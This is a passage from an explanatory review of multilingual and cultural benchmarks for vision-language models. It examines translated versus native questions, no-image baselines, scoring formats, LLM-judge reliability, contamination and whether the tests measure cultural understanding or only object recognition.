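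The exam questions avoid these problems because the examiners prepared both versions for real candidates. Most models scored too low on the Hindi exam to show a meaningful gap, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 62.9% in English and 56.9% in Hindi. On the separate Telugu exam, it scored 54.2% in English and 45.9% in Telugu. These gaps of 6 and 8 points are good evidence that the model was weaker in Hindi and Telugu, though with 192 and 325 questions their exact sizes are uncertain. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better in Hindi than in English on the exam questions in *mmJEE-Eval*, so a better model can close the Hindi gap.

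The parallel versions also help to explain mistakes. The researchers sorted GPT-4.1's errors on the Telugu VAANI photographs by cause. In English, 17% came from missing knowledge about India and 15% from failing to interpret the image in its Indian context. In Telugu, both figures were 16%. Comparing the two versions shows that better Telugu wouldn't fix these errors, since the model made them at about the same rate in English.

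### What a perfect translation would still miss

A flawless Tamil version of ScienceQA would show whether a model can answer, in Tamil, questions from an English-language school science test. A Tamil Nadu textbook may cover different topics and use Tamil labels, so the results wouldn't show whether the model can help with a diagram in that textbook.

The choice of questions also affects how well a test predicts what local users think of a model. Lin and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks, in which results on translated tests had a correlation of 0.47 with local people's judgments, compared with 0.68 for tests written in the local language. Translation errors may explain part of the difference, but correcting them wouldn't make the translated questions more relevant to local users.

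Some subjects never get into a translated test. Many of MaRVL's Tamil concepts, for example, are missing from WordNet, so a test built from a WordNet-based image collection has no questions about them to translate.

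## Do the questions need the picture, and does the scoring change the result?

A question about a Tamil wedding, written in natural Tamil, still doesn't test vision if its wording gives away the answer. The simplest check is the no-image baseline, the score a model gets without the picture. The closer this is to the score with the picture, the less the test measures vision.

The baseline score without the picture should be compared with the score for guessing. On four-option questions, a baseline of 30% is only 5 points above chance. On free-text questions with exact-match scoring, guessing scores about zero, so 30% would mean the model can answer almost a third of the questions from the text alone.

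### Current models without the picture

In 2026, Kołos and colleagues removed the pictures from their Polish test and left the prompts unchanged. Their experiment provides the best recent evidence from a cultural benchmark on whether the questions need the picture.

| Model | Multiple choice, with → without picture | Yes/no, with → without | Free text, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (reasoning) | 65.9% → 29.1% | 83.9% → 54.2% | 64.5% → 12.1% |
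| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 64.1% → 24.1% | 80.5% → 54.1% | 55.7% → 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% → 24.0% | 78.7% → 52.2% | 56.6% → 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3% → 4.4% | 80.5% → 48.3% | 54.9% → 1.0% |
| Random guessing | 0.4% | 50% | 0% |

Without the picture, the yes/no scores fall almost to chance, and the models can answer few of the free-text questions.

The multiple-choice scores are harder to interpret because of how Kołos and colleagues mark them. They ask each question several times with the options in different positions, and give credit only if the model is right every time. GPT-5.4's score of 24.0% is no better than a model could get without knowing any of the answers, if it chose the option it found most plausible wherever that option appeared. With 4.3 options per question on average, such a model would be right about a quarter of the time. A model that picked letters at random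 would score far lower, because it would have to guess right every time. With four options, it would succeed on one question in 256, or 0.4%.

Claude's very low scores probably mean that it often declined to answer. Declining is sensible when there is no picture, but it makes the picture's contribution look larger than it is.

The Polish baselines are also low because the researchers used language models to find questions that didn't need the picture, then rewrote or removed them. General tests can have much higher baselines. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored between 57% and 94% with the image and between 49% and 60% without it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna fell from 88.4% to 54.3%. These questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for part of the baseline.

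Pooling several models makes the problem look worse. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%) were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. But if five models guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 76% of the time. The paper warns that this count doesn't measure how many questions can be answered from the text alone.

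In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models lost 34 to 61 points on the basic questions without the image. Models lost 32 to 48 points overall on the Polish test, so its questions seem to depend on the pictures about as much.

Kołos and colleagues also ran the opposite test, removing the question but keeping the picture and the answer options. The leading models still scored between 40% and 56% on multiple choice, only 5 to 17 points lower than with the question. If a photograph shows a castle and only one option is a castle, for example, a model can guess what the question was. Models therefore often don't need the question to answer these items, although they do need the picture. Free-text scores fell to zero, as expected.

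*BLEnD-Vis* (2025) compares questions that use a picture with text versions that name what the picture shows. For example, it shows a picture of snails and asks where "this seafood" is popular, then asks the same question in text with the word "snail". A model that gets only the text version right knows the fact but may not have recognised the snails. Just removing the picture from the first question can't reveal this, because the model then doesn't know which food the question is about.

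### IndicVisionBench without its pictures

Faraz and colleagues tested three models on the questions about IndicVisionBench's 106 parallel pictures without showing them the pictures. GPT-4o again graded the answers out of 10. The scores for Indian languages below are averages over all ten languages.

| Model | Language | Short answers, without → with picture | Long answers, without → with picture |
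|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | 4.14 → 8.22 | 6.58 → 9.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Indian languages | 4.59 → 7.93 | 8.15 → 9.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | English | 3.25 → 6.98 | 6.43 → 8.70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Indian languages | 4.18 → 6.65 | 7.32 → 8.28 |
| Chitrarth-1 | English | 4.18 → 5.95 | 6.37 → 7.49 |
| Chitrarth-1 | Indian languages | 4.10 → 5.45 | 6.57 → 7.33 |

Faraz and colleagues conclude from the drops in score that the questions need the pictures. This is true on average, but a score of 4 out of 10 without a picture is surprisingly high. We can't tell from the averages whether the model got four in ten questions completely right or got partial credit on nearly all of them.

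A model could probably guess the answers to some questions without the picture. If a question asked for the main grain in "this South Indian pancake", the model could answer "rice". Lenient grading could also raise the score. The judge's instructions define a high score as a close match to the reference answer and a low score as an unrelated reply, but they don't define the scores in between. If the answer is a particular folk dance, the judge might give 3 or 4 points for "a traditional dance".

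The similar baselines suggest that grading plays a large part in the scores without pictures. Gemini clearly does better than Chitrarth on questions about India when both are given the picture. If the scores without pictures came mainly from knowledge, Gemini should lead there too, but the two are level in English and only half a point apart in the Indian languages.

Whatever the cause, the useful part of the scale starts at about 4. With the pictures, Gemini's English score is 1.4 times Chitrarth's. But the pictures add 4.1 points to Gemini's score and only 1.8 to Chitrarth's, so the ordinary scores greatly understate the difference in how much the two models gain from them.

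The long-answer questions are a poor test of vision. Gemini averaged 8.15 in the Indian languages without pictures, while Chitrarth averaged 7.33 with pictures. Gemini without pictures also beat GPT-4o with pictures in Kannada, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. A model seems able to earn most of the marks by writing a fluent paragraph about the subject named in the question.

Without pictures, Gemini's long answers also scored lower in English than in any Indian language. It may have pointed out the missing picture more often in English, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B apparently did in the six-language science audit. If so, Gemini made up answers more often in Hindi or Tamil, and the judge gave it marks for them.

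Faraz and colleagues told the model that drafted their questions to write ones that could be answered only by looking at the image, but their checklist for human annotators doesn't include trying a question without it. CVQA's annotators did check whether questions needed the image. The no-image test covers only written answers, so it doesn't show how many of the four-option questions a model could answer from the text alone.

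DRISHTIKON has a higher risk of including questions that don't need their pictures, because Maji and colleagues chose the pictures after writing the questions. At least one of the multi-hop questions, about the *gudi*, hardly needs its picture. Testing models without the images would show how many other questions don't need theirs.

### How the format changes the ranking

On IndicVisionBench's English questions, the same four models take the top four places in every format. The order of the four smaller models changes with the format. The table gives each smaller model's rank among all eight.

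| Model | Four options | True/false | Short answer | Long answer | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangea-7B | 5th | 8th | 5th | 7th | 5th |
| Chitrarth-1 | 6th | 6th | 6th | 5th | 8th |
| PALO | 7th | 7th | 7th | 6th | 6th |
| Maya | 8th | 5th | 8th | 8th | 7th |

Pangea scored 85% on the four-option questions, 37% on true/false and 0.67 out of 10 on the adversarial questions, which contain a false assumption. All three scores are for the same pictures, so they can't all measure how much Pangea knows about India.

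The true/false score is below chance, perhaps because the exact-match rule rejected some replies. Another possible cause is yes-bias, a tendency to accept any statement. A model that always answers "true" would score 37% if 37% of the statements were true. Yes-bias alone wouldn't explain why Pangea did much better in Hindi than in English on the same parallel statements, unless the bias differed between the languages. Counting how often Pangea answered "true", "false" or something unreadable would show which explanation is right.

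Yes-bias would also hurt a model on the adversarial questions, where it has to contradict the user. The marking scheme for these questions is flawed too, because the judge gives 5 points for rejecting the false assumption or merely doubting it. The model can get up to 5 more for identifying what the picture shows. A program that replied "I can't confirm that" to every question should get about 5 out of 10, well above GPT-4o's 2.95 and not far below Gemini's 5.79.

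Models can favor a particular letter in multiple-choice questions, which is called option-position bias. This bias lowers a model's score when the correct answers are evenly spread over A to D, but can raise it when the model's preferred letter is correct more often than the others. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, tested eight language models on text-only questions about Igbo culture in Nigeria, then shuffled the options. Six models scored lower after the shuffle, and the drop was statistically significant for four, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

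Rotating the options, as Kołos and colleagues do, greatly reduces this bias but makes the test much stricter. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3.5-397B scored 45.3% on their multiple-choice questions and 51.9% on their free-text ones, although free-text questions are usually harder.

Uzor and colleagues also asked the same questions with and without answer options. They used a sample of 59 questions, each given in three combinations of English and Igbo. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation 2.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%.

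Some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. One question is about a proverb on sharing first with the extended family and then within the household. One of its wrong options says that people must divide resources strictly into equal portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism", which a model could reject from its tone alone.

But the gap is larger than the effect of the options alone, because the free-text version required an explanation of two to four sentences, which is harder than choosing a letter. Only one person graded the answers, and a second might have been less strict. Tonja and colleagues' picture test of African cultures allows a fairer comparison, because its free-text version just leaves out the options.

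### How far LLM judges agree with people

On IndicVisionBench, GPT-4o graded its own answers as well as the other models'. Judge models can favour answers in their own style, but the scores show no obvious sign of this, though they could hide a small bias. On the parallel short answers, GPT-4o gave itself lower scores than it gave Llama 4 and Gemma 3 in nearly every Indian language. In English, its scores put it second on the main set, and it also ranked second on the four-option questions, which need no judge.

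Studies disagree on whether models acting as judges overrate their own text, known as self-preference. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) cites two 2024 papers that found they do. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found no such effect in Indian-language health advice, though they could test for it in only two model families.

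GPT-4o could be impartial and still grade replies wrongly, because it was given only the question, the reference answer and the reply, without the picture. If a model correctly identified something that the reference answer left out, GPT-4o couldn't verify it. Faraz and colleagues acknowledge that LLM grading may miss cultural details, but they don't compare GPT-4o's grades with those of native speakers.

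The most relevant evidence on this comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who used 1,182 text answers in eight Indian languages, each graded by three people and five LLM judges. The table shows the average correlation between two graders, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Criterion | Two people | A judge and a person | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
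| Made-up content | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

On task quality, which covers requirements that a grader can verify, the judges agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. On the other two criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Adding more judges didn't solve this, and the researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would agree with people less on these two criteria than another person would.

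Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Peinl and Tischler's three judges agreed almost perfectly on the German answers, but relying on their agreement was less risky because they were comparing a name with a reference name, which is easy to verify. IndicVisionBench's short answers are closer to this task than its long ones, so the grades for the short answers are probably more reliable.

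Other studies also find that judges are better at assessing language than culture. Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's grades with those of one expert native speaker of Igbo. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.83 on language quality but less than 0.12 on cultural accuracy. The expert gave almost every answer zero for accuracy, which tends to lower this statistic, but Gemini's accuracy grades were still far higher than the expert's.

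In *DIWALI* (2025), two small LLM judges also gave higher marks for Indian cultural relevance than five human graders did.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) shows that a judge can be very consistent across runs without finding what people find, so running it twice isn't a sufficient check. Its judge looked for cultural errors in stories for five African communities. Repeated runs agreed well on which passages contained errors, averaging 0.78 out of 1, but the judge's exact matches with human markings scored only 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in isiXhosa. Marking exactly the same words is hard, and the human markers agreed with each other less than the judge's repeated runs did.

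Judges do much better with simple labels. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Gemma 4 31B labelled replies as refusals or not. Native speakers agreed with 96% of its labels in Hindi and 93% in Bengali and Tamil, but only 79% in Telugu, where four prompts caused most of the disagreements. In *Script Gap* (2025), a judge decided whether a model had understood a patient's message, typed in Roman letters, in an Indian language or Nepali. Overall, the judge agreed with people 86% of the time, but this comparison used only 20 messages per language.

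The results don't allow a simple ranking of languages by how well judges handle them. Mukherjee and colleagues found the smallest difference between judge-judge and judge-person agreement in Telugu and the largest in Bengali, but in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, the Telugu labels were the least reliable. A judge therefore needs checking in each language and for each task.

Researchers often skip this step. The 2026 survey found 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with people or trusted labels in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. Ten used a GPT model as the only judge.

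Kołos and colleagues avoid LLM judges for their main scores because a judge with cultural gaps can't reliably measure cultural competence. They use exact matching instead, which leads to other mistakes. It rejects "Powstanie Warszawskie" for the Warsaw Uprising because standard Polish writes the name in lower case. It could also reject a correct technical description of some socialist-era housing blocks because they are commonly called *wielka płyta* ("large panel"). To reduce such cases, they prescribe the form of the answer or accept several versions. This makes scoring repeatable but limits what they can ask.

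### When a contestant helps to write the test

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top-scoring model on IndicVisionBench, helped draft the questions and drafted the reference answers, which may have given it two advantages. A model can only generate questions about facts it has learned, so the benchmark may not test the facts Gemini hasn't learned. Gemini's replies may also resemble the reference answers in wording and detail, and the judge rewards a close match.

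The way the researchers made the questions limits the first advantage. Gemini worked from a caption based on people's keywords, so it could write about an Aipan painting that it wouldn't have recognised by itself. But any facts beyond the caption, such as how artists prepare the surface, came from Gemini unless a reviewer changed them.

Gemini also seems to be strong without this help. It made the fewest errors on the scanned pages, where Wikisource volunteers had provided the correct text, but this is evidence that it reads Indian scripts well, not that it knows about Indian festivals. On the parallel four-option questions in English, where the wording of a reference answer can't help, it beat GPT-4o by 94% to 90%. Gemini also drafted those questions, so this lead may be partly due to its choice of topics.

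Gemini was probably the best of the eight models, but we can't tell from the results by how much. If GPT-4o drafted the questions for half of the pictures and Gemini's lead were smaller on that half, the difference would roughly measure how much the other questions favor Gemini.

Human reviewers can fix wrong facts, ambiguous questions and clumsy translations. They are less effective at removing a model's influence on the choice of questions, because they have little reason to replace a draft they find nothing wrong with. Reference answers have the same problem, since a correct answer can keep Gemini's wording and choice of details.

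DRISHTIKON avoids this conflict. People wrote its original questions, and although Gemini translated them, none of the models tested was a Gemini model.

### Pictures that models may have seen before

Contamination means that test material was in a model's training data. Most of the pictures in IndicVisionBench's question track came from Google searches, so many models may have trained on some of them. Photographs on the web often have captions, and a model that trained on a picture captioned "Aipan art from Kumaon" might name the art form because it memorized that picture, but fail to recognize the same style in a new photograph.

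A picture being public doesn't show that a model memorised it or scored higher as a result. The questions were also new, so a model that had memorised the caption would still have to work out the answer. And models are supposed to learn what Aipan looks like from photographs on the web. Reusing those photographs in a benchmark is a problem only because the benchmark then can't test whether this knowledge extends to new ones.

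A no-image baseline doesn't detect this kind of contamination. A model that has memorised the photograph and its caption still needs to see the photograph to recall them, so removing the picture lowers its score, as it would for a model that hadn't memorised them. Having people correct the questions can't help either, because the picture stays the same.

The best check is to use private photographs. About 29% of the pictures in the Polish benchmark came from annotators' own collections, and each picture has a source label, so researchers can compare scores on private and public pictures. Romero and colleagues made this comparison for CVQA and found only small differences, but the private and public pictures showed different subjects.

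Faraz and colleagues could make the same comparison with their volunteers' 615 photographs, which have almost 3,700 English questions. To separate the effect of memory from the effect of subject matter, they would need to compare pictures of the same subject, such as a volunteer's photograph of a temple and a web photograph of the same temple.

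## Do the benchmarks test understanding of a culture or recognition of its well-known objects?

A model can name a temple in a photograph it has never seen without knowing why visitors leave their shoes outside, or how people react if someone doesn't. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) points out that cultural benchmarks with pictures have mostly tested the recognition of objects such as foods, clothing and landmarks. Critics also object that most benchmarks treat a country or an Indian state as a single culture.

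### The criticism and the reply

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 benchmarks, nearly all for text models. It sorts what a benchmark can test into facts and objects, shared values, behaviour in a particular situation, and stereotypes. Asking for the name of a dosa tests facts, while asking how a guest can politely refuse a second one tests behaviour. The paper finds that most prominent benchmarks test facts or values. Anthropologists, by contrast, study culture as something people practise, argue about and change.

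AlKhamissi and colleagues also criticise the use of countries as labels for culture. They would keep the country as one label among several, alongside local, cross-border and diaspora communities. The benchmark SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, although languages, religions and families cross those borders and differ within them. Labelling by Indian state causes the same problem on a smaller scale, as disagreements among DRISHTIKON's annotators showed.

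*Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) argues that a model can learn only stereotypes from descriptions of how a group behaves, such as "Japanese people bow when they meet". Many cultural facts come from such descriptions, which record what people consider typical. Whether people bow, to whom, and how deeply all depend on the situation.

AlKhamissi and colleagues set aside datasets such as CVQA because pictures need their own framework. In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) propose five frameworks, drawing on cultural studies, visual studies and semiotics, the study of signs and their meanings. For a wedding photograph, this could mean asking what the colours stand for and whom the photographer had in mind, as well as what the bride's dress is called.

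The practical case for simple questions is that researchers can count them and check the answers. Two people from Tamil Nadu can quickly agree on what a dish is called, but they might struggle to agree on what a festival means. Even Bagheri Nezhad, who stresses how little of a culture each proxy captures, doesn't consider such proxies useless.

Simple questions have also exposed large failures. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024) introduced CulturalVQA and found that models did much better on North American cultures than on African-Islamic ones. On Ethiopia, the lowest-scoring country, the best open model trailed the best closed one by almost 30 points. A model that can't recognise Ethiopian food is unlikely to give good advice about the customs of eating it with others.

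The same results show that a question's topic doesn't reliably indicate how much cultural understanding it tests. Models did better on clothing, rituals and traditions than on food and drink. "What is this ceremony called?" and "What is this dish called?" can both be answered with a name, even though rituals seem like a deeper subject than food.

### Naming the country and naming the object

*IndiaCultureVL-Bench* (2026) tests two levels of recognition separately by asking which country a picture belongs to and what it shows. It has 100 generated images in 25 Indian categories, including foods, textiles, dances and monuments. The paper tested four small open models: InternVL3-1B, Gemma3-4B, Qwen3-VL 2B and LFM 2.5 VL.

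The models' average scores ranged from 84% to 99.9% for naming the country, but from 45% to 84% for naming the item. They did especially badly on the veena (a stringed instrument), the tabla (a pair of drums), kathak dance, and food and drink such as butter chicken and lassi. They often identified an item as Indian but failed to name it.

The country scores are less impressive than they look, because every image shows something Indian and a program that always answered "India" would score 100%. Adding similar pictures from Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal would make the question much harder. The item scores have a different weakness. A generated picture of lassi may show only a glass of something white, which a person might not be able to name either.

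The paper also varied the prompts. When the name "Yuki" followed the question, InternVL3-1B's country accuracy fell from 93% to 9%. Based on a further experiment, the paper attributed most of this drop to the presence of any signature at the end, and a smaller part to the name not being Indian. When the prompt gave the user a non-Indian background, LFM 2.5 VL relabelled Indian items as Japanese ones, such as tempura and kimono. The pictures hadn't changed, so the new labels came from the user's stated background.

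### The same fact in words and in pictures

*BLEnD-Vis* tests whether a model still gets everyday facts right when the wording changes or pictures replace text. The facts come from BLEnD, a text dataset of answers from people in 16 regions about their food, sports, holidays, schools, families and work. The researchers started with 500 English question templates and kept 313 whose answers a picture can show.

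Each fact appears in three forms, all with four options. The original question gives a region and asks for the thing, such as a popular seafood. The other two ask for the region. The reworded text question names the thing, and the picture question shows it. Each form has 21,782 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated the 4,916 pictures.

| Model | Original text | Reworded text | Picture | Reworded text and picture both right |
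|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 63.4% | 92.0% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.9% | 57.3% | 86.0% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 58.5% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 48.0% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 54.3% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| Mean of 12 models | 54.0% | 52.0% | 69.8% | 42.2% |

Rewording lowered the average only slightly. The paper puts more weight on the last column and concludes that the models connect words and pictures poorly. But when GPT-4o was inconsistent, it almost always answered correctly with the picture and incorrectly with the reworded text. This happened on 31% of the facts. When it answered the reworded text correctly, it also answered the picture question correctly 96% of the time.

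The picture may contain more clues. The image generator's prompt named the region as well as the thing, so a picture of a school lunch might include a typical classroom or uniform. A model could then identify the region without knowing anything about the lunch. Scores on generated pictures were within 1.7 points of scores on real photographs, so generated pictures don't seem unusually easy, but backgrounds in real photographs may also reveal the region.

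The scores by region, averaged over the 12 models, show another problem with asking where something comes from.

| Region | Original text | Reworded text | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9% | 77.4% | 80.9% |
| China | 61.9% | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| Indonesia | 52.8% | 59.0% | 73.5% |
| West Java | 44.2% | 44.3% | 59.3% |
| Algeria | 50.7% | 36.8% | 53.3% |
| North Korea | 49.5% | 35.5% | 55.5% |

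Rewording the questions raised the American score by 12.5 points and lowered the Algerian one by 14. The researchers suggest that models fall back on well-known regions when they are unsure. A model that guesses "United States" whenever that is an option will get more American questions right and more Algerian ones wrong, so its American score partly measures this habit. The original questions avoid this problem because they already name the region.

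Even on the original questions, the models scored almost 9 points lower on West Java than on Indonesia, the country it belongs to. This supports the objection to treating countries as single cultures, since a single score for Indonesia would not have shown the difference.

The researchers then trained four models on the reworded text questions. The models' scores on the picture questions rose by an average of 16 points, and PaliGemma2's rose from 53% to 93%. The test questions came from templates that weren't in the training set, so the models probably learned how to handle this type of question more than new cultural facts. PaliGemma2's low original score was therefore weak evidence that it lacked the cultural knowledge.

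All the text in *BLEnD-Vis* is in English, and the benchmark includes only answers that a picture can show, which excludes most values, norms and rituals. The researchers also warn that generated images may show a generic version of a dish instead of the local variant.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

Some newer tests use minimal pairs, two items that differ in only one detail. A model can't get both right by relying on what they share.

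*MiSCHiEF* (Banerjee, Madi and colleagues, 2026) contains 279 cultural pairs, each with two captions and two generated images. One caption might describe a person wearing kente, a Ghanaian cloth, and the other a person wearing a poncho. GPT-4o picked the right image for a caption 93% of the time, but matched both captions to both images only 57% of the time.

GPT-4o's score probably dropped because it had trouble keeping track of two images and two captions in one prompt. The drop can't come from a lack of cultural knowledge, because a model that can pick the right image for either caption knows everything it needs to match both. A model with 93% accuracy on single captions would still get both right about 87% of the time if its errors on the two were independent.

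The yes-or-no version is more informative. Phi 3.5, a small Microsoft model, accepted at least 97% of the correct captions but rejected only 42% to 58% of the wrong ones. LLaVA-Next-Video accepted every caption, right or wrong. GPT-4o was more balanced, rejecting 83% to 86% of the wrong captions. A test with only correct captions would have ranked LLaVA-Next-Video first. Models also tend to accept the false assumptions in IndicVisionBench questions that contain them.

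*MiSCHiEF* requires closer attention than an ordinary naming question, but telling kente from a poncho is still recognition. NormViz, a benchmark by Yerukola and colleagues, uses pairs to test social norms. In one pair, a guest at a Japanese celebration gives the host a plate decorated with either three or four fish. The plate with four can cause offence because one Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death".

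The benchmark has 3,272 image pairs for 16 countries. Yerukola and colleagues took written norms from three text benchmarks and used GPT-4o to select those that a picture could show. About 93% of the images are generated or edited by AI, and the rest are from the web. Given the country, the model labels each image as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit only if it labels both images in a pair correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 11% of the time.

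| Model | Pairs right, from the images | Pairs right, from written descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 37.2% |

Replacing the images with descriptions doubled GPT-5.2's score, so some of its errors come from misinterpreting the pictures. But the descriptions also point out the detail that matters, such as "chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice", which the model would have to pick out for itself in a picture of a whole dinner table. Even with the descriptions, GPT-5.2 got more than half of the pairs wrong, which Yerukola and colleagues attribute to a lack of cultural knowledge and judgement.

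The labels may also account for some of the errors, since a polite everyday gesture could reasonably count as either "significant" or "neutral". Yerukola and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, on 64,000 generated images of norms outside the test set, and its score rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, above Gemini's. The model may therefore have improved mainly by learning how the benchmark uses its labels. A low score without such training doesn't necessarily mean a model would give bad advice about dinner in Japan.

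### Comics, paintings and other people's thoughts

*Culture in a Frame* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces C³B, a benchmark of 1,023 generated comic images that combine several cultures, because photographs often show only one. The model has to identify the cultures and typical objects in each image, then whether there is a "cultural conflict", and finally which objects conflict with which culture. Qwen2.5-VL chose the right cultures 54% of the time, but no model got more than 4% of the final questions right.

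This final score is hard to interpret because the question builds on the model's earlier answers, so mistakes carry over. Three graduate students also averaged only 60% on this question for the easiest images and 35% for the hardest.

Song and colleagues also define "conflict" oddly, counting any image that shows two cultures. A woman in a kimono eating pizza is an example, even if nobody in the picture objects. The students answered the yes-or-no question perfectly, but anyone could do so by counting cultures, so it doesn't test whether a model understands a real disagreement over customs. Under this definition, the ordinary life of many immigrant families also counts as a conflict.

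VULCA-Bench, the art benchmark of Yu and colleagues, has a more convincing account of depth. It divides the interpretation of a work into five levels. For a Chinese ink painting of plum blossom, they would be roughly as follows:

| Level | What a critic might discuss |
|---|---|
| 1. Visual perception | The plum blossom and the composition |
| 2. Technique | Ink wash |
| 3. Symbolism | Resilience in hard times |
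| 4. History | The tradition of the "Four Gentlemen", to which the artist belongs |
| 5. Aesthetic philosophy | *Qiyun shengdong*, or "spirit resonance" |

Specialists wrote critiques of 7,410 works, guided by checklists of 25 to 30 topics for each artistic tradition. Yu and colleagues then had five models write critiques of 336 works and used keywords to count how many of the topics those critiques mentioned. For all five models, coverage was 31 to 40 percentage points lower at the last three levels than at the first two. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 89% to 58%, and GPT-4o from 87% to 47%.

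Part of the drop may reflect what critics normally write about. The specialists' own critiques covered at least 93% of the topics at the first two levels but only 70% to 89% at the higher ones, even though the specialists had the checklists. A model may also know what plum blossom stands for and not mention it, so asking directly would be a better test of its knowledge of symbolism. Using a keyword doesn't prove understanding either. Yu and colleagues found that models used terms such as *qiyun shengdong* without explaining where the quality appears in the painting, and experts accepted only 78% of the keyword matches as correct.

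*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* tests whether models can work out what people in a picture think, feel or intend, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. The benchmark has 5,095 four-option questions about 394 pictures. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and two annotators checked them. Topics include emotions, breaches of social norms, and false beliefs, where a person in the scene is mistaken about what is going on.

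Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from January 2025, scored 93.9%, close to the 98.3% that people achieved on a sample. False beliefs were the hardest, with scores from 19% to 83% depending on the model. The high overall score is poor evidence of visual understanding, because on the pictures from CulturalVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 95.7% with the image and 94.6% without it.

### Stereotypes, disagreement and the right answer

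An attempt to avoid stereotypes helped cause that problem. The annotators removed questions that showed people in an undignified way, so most of the correct answers describe people as happy, competent or calm. One question asks what a group of children is feeling. The correct answer is happiness, and the other options are disappointment, nervousness and confusion. A model can choose the most positive option without seeing the children. The researchers could have kept the pictures respectful and still made the test harder by offering several equally positive options.

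Other tests risk rewarding stereotypes. If the only correct label for the plate with four fish is "inappropriate", a model gets credit for applying a general rule about Japanese people, even though some hosts may not care about the number. The most helpful reply would be that some people would mind, but a model can't give that answer using the three labels. Image generators can add to the problem by drawing the best-known version of a festival or garment, so that a model gets credit for recognising the cliché.

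Disagreement within a culture makes it hard to decide what counts as correct. Yerukola and colleagues had three people from the relevant country label each pair and kept only pairs with majority agreement. They also removed bad images and pairs in which both images got the same label, which left 3,272 of 8,456 candidates. Requiring a majority gives a cleaner answer key, but it means the benchmark can't test whether a model knows that people dispute a norm. Some of the norms had already been through a similar filter because they came from NormAd, one of the text benchmarks that AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise for treating the majority's answer as the truth.

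AlKhamissi and colleagues would instead record several accepted answers, with the annotators' reasons and some information about who they are. This would help with real cultural disagreements, but annotators can also disagree because one of them misread the question or missed a detail in the picture. The reasons would help to distinguish such mistakes from cultural differences.

CulturalVQA already collects about three answers per question, which allows for some variation. Open-ended questions can also help. Bagheri Nezhad cites research in which open-ended formats led to different conclusions from multiple choice, partly because models could give plausible answers that the fixed options left out.

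The newer benchmarks also differ greatly in who approved the answers.

| Benchmark | Who checked the material | Language |
|---|---|---|
| BLEnD-Vis | Three annotators, using search engines for unfamiliar things; they saw about 10% of the pictures | English |
| MiSCHiEF | Manual checks, but no full study with reviewers from different cultures | English |
| NormViz | 212 people from the 16 countries | English |
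| C³B | Manual checks of drafts by an AI model | Five target languages, only in a translation task |
| VULCA-Bench | One to three specialists per tradition, plus a reviewer | Chinese and English critiques |
| Theory-of-mind test | Two annotators with a 40-hour course on the cultures shown | English |

Local people and specialists are authorities on different questions. A specialist in Mughal painting should decide whether a model has confused it with Persian painting, but has no special authority on how a family in Lucknow greets its guests. Two annotators with 40 hours of training can catch obvious mistakes about many countries, but they can't speak for the people in the pictures. Local annotators can't settle everything either, since three people recruited online may share an age group, a class or a city.

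### What happens to language coverage

The questions in almost all of these tests are in English, including two tests that draw on multilingual sources. BLEnD covers 13 languages, but *BLEnD-Vis* uses only its English templates. The theory-of-mind test takes some of its pictures from CVQA, which has questions in 31 languages, but evaluates models only in English.

Keeping to one language simplifies comparisons. *BLEnD-Vis* can attribute a change in score to the wording or the picture without checking 13 translations. Limiting the languages also makes it easier to find qualified people. Yu and colleagues chose Chinese and English partly because their specialists could work in both, and for Korean art they found only one suitable annotator. They acknowledge that the English critiques may lose some of the meaning of Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian terms.

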